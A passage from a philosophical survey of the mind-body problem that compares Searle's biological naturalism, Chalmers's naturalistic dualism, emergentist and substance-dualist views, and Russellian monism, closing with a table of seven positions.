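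This also explains why the piston's solidity can do things without violating closure. The piston is nothing but its molecules, so whatever they do because they hold together, it does because it is solid. If firing constituted pain, pain could share its powers in the same way. But Searle says that the firing causes the pain and the pain is not just the firing. Sepetyi replies that an effect does not get its cause's powers simply by being its effect. He compares Searle's position to crediting an athlete's red hair with the power to lift weights because the athlete can lift them.

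Sepetyi thinks Searle tries to hold three incompatible claims: experience is irreducible, the physical world is causally closed, and experience has physical effects. He concludes that Searle has given up the third, as epiphenomenalists do. Prata (2023), in *Irredutibilidade ontológica da consciência e dualismo de propriedades no naturalismo biológico*, also finds Searle's view incoherent, especially in what it implies about mental causation.

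Searle could answer that his critics are still using the old vocabulary, but a new one would not remove the disagreement. Sepetyi imagines a dualist who uses "physical" for everything natural and invents the word "schmysical" for what people used to call physical. He now says that pain is physical but not schmysical, and believes exactly what he believed before. Searle's readers wanted to know whether pain is physical in Meehl and Sellars's narrow sense, not just whether it is part of the natural world.

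Searle gave another reply in a 1997 review of Chalmers's book. He granted that we can imagine a world with our physical structure and no consciousness, but only by imagining that the laws of nature are different. With different laws we can also imagine that pigs fly, and nobody concludes that flying isn't physical. But flying pigs would need different laws for the particles in pigs, such as a different law of gravity. Zombies, if they are conceivable at all, are conceivable with every law about particles unchanged. We only have to remove the law connecting brains with experience, and property dualists believe in just such a separately removable law.

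Searle also described the irreducibility of pain more modestly, writing that a complete description of the brain's objective features would not describe its subjective ones. That is a claim about descriptions, and many physicalists accept it. *How can Searle avoid property dualism?* tries to support Searle in a similar way. It says his argument needs help if his view is to lie between dualism and materialism. It points out that none of us can experience our own brain as a brain, and warns against inferring what exists from this limit on what we can know. This is probably the best way to save Searle from dualism, but it brings him very close to physicalists who believe in phenomenal concepts.

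In *Rationality in Action* (2001), however, Searle argued that a person's reasons incline her towards a decision without settling it, and that we have to suppose that a self makes the decision. This self is neither the body nor a series of experiences. Sepetyi regards the result as an odd hybrid of property and substance dualism, because Searle adds an irreducible self but still says that the brain, not the self, has the experiences.

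In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth also uses the term "biological naturalism", for the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He doubts that running the right computation is enough for consciousness, since a computer that simulates a rainstorm doesn't make anything wet, and what brains do may be inseparable from the living material that does it. He thinks real artificial consciousness is unlikely on AI's current path but becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things.

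### Naturalistic dualism

Chalmers accepts the word "dualism", which Searle rejected, and in *The Conscious Mind* he calls his view naturalistic dualism. It is dualist because he takes experience to be a basic feature that the physical facts don't fix, and naturalistic because he thinks experience depends on physical processes by laws that scientists could hope to discover. On his view there is no soul, and nothing happens outside the order of nature.

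Chalmers models his approach on the history of electromagnetism. Nineteenth-century physicists tried to explain electric and magnetic effects by mechanical processes. When this failed, they accepted charge and electromagnetic forces as basic and looked for the laws governing them. He thinks we should treat experience the same way and stop trying to derive it from something else.

Chalmers has also proposed a candidate for one of the laws, the principle of organisational invariance, on which two systems whose parts interact in the same pattern have the same kind of experience, whatever they are made of. He argues for it by imagining a surgeon who replaces the cook's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that respond to their neighbours exactly as the neurons did. Her behaviour can't change, so she goes on saying that her hand hurts as much as ever. If her pain were fading, she would be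 badly wrong about her own experience although nothing was wrong with her reasoning. He finds this hard to believe and concludes that the pain would stay the same. Seth would disagree, since a brain of silicon chips might not be alive.

The thought experiment is not a proof, because the possibility we are meant to reject is strange but not contradictory. But it shows how naturalistic dualism differs from a belief in souls. Chalmers proposes a general rule, and we can ask what it implies for a damaged brain or an animal.

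Chalmers's view is naturalist by the two theses Ernest Nagel set out in 1954, the primacy of organised matter and the variety of things. It holds that pain occurs only where matter has the right organisation, as the first thesis requires, and that the connection is contingent, which fits the second. A physicalist will say that this makes "naturalism" too easy to satisfy. But if the word means belief in one lawful order with nothing supernatural in it, a definition that excludes Chalmers must add physicalism.

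Some emergentists have a better reason than Searle's for disliking the word "dualism". If Hendry is right about molecules, and new basic features appear in chemistry, in living cells and again in brains, then the division between the mental and everything else is one among several. Broad pictured nature as a hierarchy of this sort. "Pluralism" would describe such a world better than "dualism". But if consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence, as Chalmers thinks, then there are just two kinds of basic feature, and "dualism" is accurate.

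### Does a new property need a new owner?

Searle concluded that on the property dualist's picture consciousness has to be "a separate thing, object, or non-property type of entity" (quoted in Feser 2009, *Searle, Aquinas, and property dualism*). In an addendum to his 2002 paper, he noted that nobody describes a brain's weight, shape or colour as something "over and above" the brain, or says that the brain "gives rise to" them. Property dualists say both things about experience, as if it were the icing on a cake. If we must use that comparison, Searle thought, experience is a state that the cake is in.

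The argument depends on the dualist's metaphors, which a dualist can drop. Physicists cannot derive an electron's charge from its mass, so the charge is an extra feature of the electron, but it isn't an extra thing attached to it. The cook's pain could similarly be an extra feature of the cook. The weights of a brain's parts add up to the brain's weight, so nobody calls that weight "over and above" the brain. A property dualist denies that pain adds up from the parts in this way.

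Some philosophers reach Searle's conclusion from a theory of what things are. On one such theory, a thing is just a bundle of its properties, so if one of the cook's properties is non-physical, she is not a wholly physical thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on emergent properties notes that many accounts of substance have this result. An emergentist can comfortably accept it, since the cook would fall short of being purely physical because of her properties, not because a soul had joined her body.

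William Hasker's argument in *The Emergent Self* (1999) starts from the unity of experience. A cook sees the red light on the stove, hears the extractor fan and feels a burn, and a single subject has all these experiences together. If that subject is her brain, and different parts of it deal with the light, the fan and the burn, then no part is aware of all three. Hasker thinks it doesn't help to say that the whole brain is aware of them if the whole does only what its parts do together. He concludes that a working brain generates a new individual, the mind, rather as a magnet generates a magnetic field. On this view, called emergent substance dualism, the mind depends on the brain and also acts on it.

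Hasker has a good objection to anyone who thinks the cook's awareness is a sum of smaller contributions, but strong emergentists deny this. They think her experience is a new feature of the whole that isn't divided among its parts. Two entangled electrons can have a joint state that isn't made up of a separate state for each, and physicists don't posit a third particle to have that state. So emergentists can explain the unity of the cook's experience, to the extent that Hasker can, by saying that she has one emergent state.

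Dean Zimmerman's argument, from 2010, is harder to answer. It concerns the cook's boundaries, which are vague. A skin cell may be about to fall off, and a sodium ion may be on its way out of her brain. Suppose that just 100 atoms are borderline cases. Each could count as in or out, so the number of slightly different collections of atoms that might be the cook is

2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10³⁰

We normally ignore this. All the collections weigh about sixty kilos, and nobody needs to know which of them is on the scales. A physicalist can treat pain in the same relaxed way. But an emergentist says that pain is a basic property and that a basic law determines when it occurs. The emergentist then has four options:

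- *All of the collections hurt.* Then about 10³⁰ subjects are in pain at the stove.
- *Exactly one of them hurts.* Then the law favours one collection over another that differs from it by a single atom, which seems arbitrary.
- *There is no fact about which of them hurts.* Then a basic law has a vague condition in it, and physicists' basic laws don't seem to be like that.
- *None of them hurts.* The pain belongs to something without vague boundaries, such as a non-physical mind.

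Zimmerman thinks this should push property dualists towards the last option. A single particle would also have no vague boundary, but it is hard to believe that the cook is a particle in her head.

O'Connor replies that the subject can be the organism. In 2003 he and Jonathan Jacobs argued that an organism with strongly emergent features is a basic thing, although it consists of parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains that, on this view, a complete account of how the world changes would have to mention such organisms. This might also give an objective basis for saying that the same organism persists while its atoms come and go. The cook's pain would then help to fix her boundary, because her parts are the atoms that jointly sustain the pain or that the pain affects, so we don't have to fix the boundary before asking whether she is in pain.

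Zimmerman could object that this boundary is vague too, because atoms contribute to the pain in different degrees. But an exact law does not need a sharp cut-off. The Earth's gravitational pull on a satellite depends on all the matter in the planet and its air, each part contributing according to its mass and distance, so physicists don't need to decide where the atmosphere ends. The strength of the cook's pain might depend just as smoothly on the surrounding atoms. The law would then be exact, and it would be definite that one pain of a certain strength was occurring.

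It would still be indefinite which atoms belong to the one who has the pain. An emergentist has to accept this or hold that there is an exact boundary we cannot find. This is a problem, but it seems smaller than those raised by a non-physical thing, since we would need to ask how a brain produces it and what happens to it during dreamless sleep.

Richard Swinburne's argument about survival uses a case in which surgeons put the left half of the cook's brain into one body and the right half into another, and both patients wake up remembering the burn. We might know every physical fact about the patients and all their memories without knowing which of them, if either, is the cook. Swinburne thinks that there must be a fact about this, and that only a soul could supply it. Others, such as Derek Parfit, deny that there has to be such a fact. O'Connor's view also gives an answer, which is that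 the operation destroys the organism that had the experience and two new subjects begin.

Even if these arguments succeed, the minds they support can differ from Descartes's. On Hasker's view, the brain produces the mind. Sepetyi says Karl Popper believed in a non-physical self that exists only together with a working brain, and calls this kind of view naturalistic substance dualism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, such views keep the spirit of emergentism if the minds they describe never "float free" of their physical basis. Chalmers has moved in this direction, and Sepetyi reports that in 2013 Chalmers described his sympathies as divided between naturalistic substance dualism and Russellian monism.

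### Strawson on brute emergence

Galen Strawson thinks that the mistake comes earlier, in the idea that experience could arise from matter that has none. His argument, from 2006, goes roughly as follows:

1. The cook's experience is real, and it arises from the matter that she consists of.
2. When one thing arises from another, something about the second must account for the first. Its arising can't be a brute fact.
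3. If matter were wholly non-experiential, nothing about it could account for experience.
4. So at least some of the basic ingredients of matter already involve experience.

Liquidity satisfies the second step. Water molecules aren't liquid, but we describe both the molecules and the liquid by their shape, size and movement, so we can see how one leads to the other. Strawson instead compares the emergence of experience to things that take up space arising from ingredients with no spatial features. He thinks both would be miracles, even if we call them emergence. Thomas Nagel had reached a similar conclusion in 1979.

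A strong emergentist will reject the second step. Every basic law is brute, because a basic law is one that nothing deeper explains. Physicists do not explain why electric charge exists, and they have added basic laws before, for electromagnetism and the weak interaction. Alexander's natural piety was an acceptance of brute facts of this kind.

Strawson's supporters can answer that it matters where the brute fact occurs. Charge is everywhere, and the laws about it apply to the simplest things there are. The emergentist's law has no effect for billions of years, until some animals develop the right sort of nervous system. O'Connor and Wong suggest in reply that the basic particles have always had a disposition to produce experience together, which needs a certain structure to trigger it. Someone who watched the early universe would not know it was there, but it would be as basic as the dispositions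 that go with mass and charge, which differ only in taking effect nearly all the time. O'Connor adds that we may reasonably expect nature to be causally unified, but not to work in the same way everywhere.

This defence is reasonable, but it is still odd, as Levine and Feigl noticed, for a basic fact to be about something so complicated. How odd it is depends partly on how many laws there are. If the smell of ammonia, the pain of a burn and the look of a red light each needed its own law, the list of unrelated brute facts would be enormous. A few general principles like Chalmers's organisational invariance would be easier to accept, though nobody has yet found principles that specify which quality goes with which process.

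### Russellian monism and panpsychism

Those who find this too much to accept can turn to Russellian monism, which places experience, or something close to it, in the inner nature that physicists' descriptions of mass and charge leave out. Russell pointed out this gap in physics in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927). Similarly, a chess rulebook specifies how a bishop moves but not whether it is made of wood or ivory.

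The view has two main versions. Panpsychists hold that the inner nature of at least some basic things is a very simple kind of experience, as Strawson concludes. Panprotopsychists hold that this inner nature is not experience but would amount to experience in the right arrangement.

If either version is right, no new law has to take effect when brains appear, and pain can again have effects without violating closure. On the panpsychist version, the physical description of the cook's brain specifies what its ingredients do, and experience is what does those things. Her cry then has one set of causes, which physicists describe from the outside. Searle extended his complaint about icing to panpsychists, but it does not seem to apply to this view, because the inner nature of matter is not a further property alongside mass and charge.

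There is no direct evidence that electrons have experiences, even simple ones. Panpsychists reply that there could hardly be any, since physicists measure only what electrons do. That is fair, but the case for panpsychism then depends entirely on its ability to explain the cook's experience, where it faces the combination problem.

William James described the problem in 1890. If twelve men are each given one word of a twelve-word sentence, and each thinks hard about his own word, nobody thinks the whole sentence, however closely the men stand together. Similarly, if each particle in the cook's brain had its own tiny feeling, that would not explain why there is one subject with one burning hand. The problem has the same source as Hasker's argument about the unity of experience, and it is worse for the panpsychist, who has to explain how many subjects make up one.

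It also brings back the explanatory gap. We seem able to conceive of all these tiny feelings occurring exactly as they do while the cook as a whole feels nothing. If that is possible, facts about the particles' experiences do not fix hers. A panpsychist could add a brute law by which simple experiences combine in organised brains, but it would take effect only in complicated things, and panpsychism was supposed to avoid laws of that kind.

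Panprotopsychists avoid the problem of combining many subjects into one, but they have to explain how ingredients without experience produce it, which is Strawson's original difficulty. They can reply that we would understand this if we knew what the ingredients were like. They may be right, but nobody can describe the ingredients, so the claim is hard to test or even assess. A third group of philosophers holds that the universe is a single conscious whole, and has to explain how it divides into separate subjects such as the cook and her sister.

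Russellian monism is therefore a real alternative to strong emergence only if someone solves the combination problem without a further law. Its supporters are right that it is not dualism in the usual sense, because it posits one kind of thing with one nature.

### Seven positions compared

Unless a cell indicates otherwise, "physical" in the table has Wilson's meaning, on which nothing physical is fundamentally mental. Naturalistic dualism shares a row with other forms of strong emergentism because they differ only over closure and the name. The last column gives the labels that holders of each view typically choose, which their critics do not always accept.

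| Position | Is there a non-physical thing? | Do the physical facts fix experience? | Is closure kept? | Do its holders call it naturalist or materialist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reductive materialism | No | Yes, because experience is physical | Yes | Both |
| Non-reductive physicalism | No | Yes, by realising it | Yes | Both, though "physicalist" is more common |
| Biological naturalism | No | Searle says that the brain causes it; critics answer that this is not enough | Yes | Naturalist, and neither materialist nor dualist |
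| Russellian monism | No | Only if "physical" includes the inner nature of matter | Yes | Usually naturalist; Strawson also says "physicalist" |
| Strong emergentism, including naturalistic dualism | No | No, a further law is needed | Yes if only qualities are new, no if powers are | Naturalist, not materialist |
| Emergent substance dualism | Yes, one that the brain produces | No | Usually not | Sometimes naturalist, never materialist |
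| Cartesian dualism | Yes, one that could exist without a body | No | Usually not | Neither |
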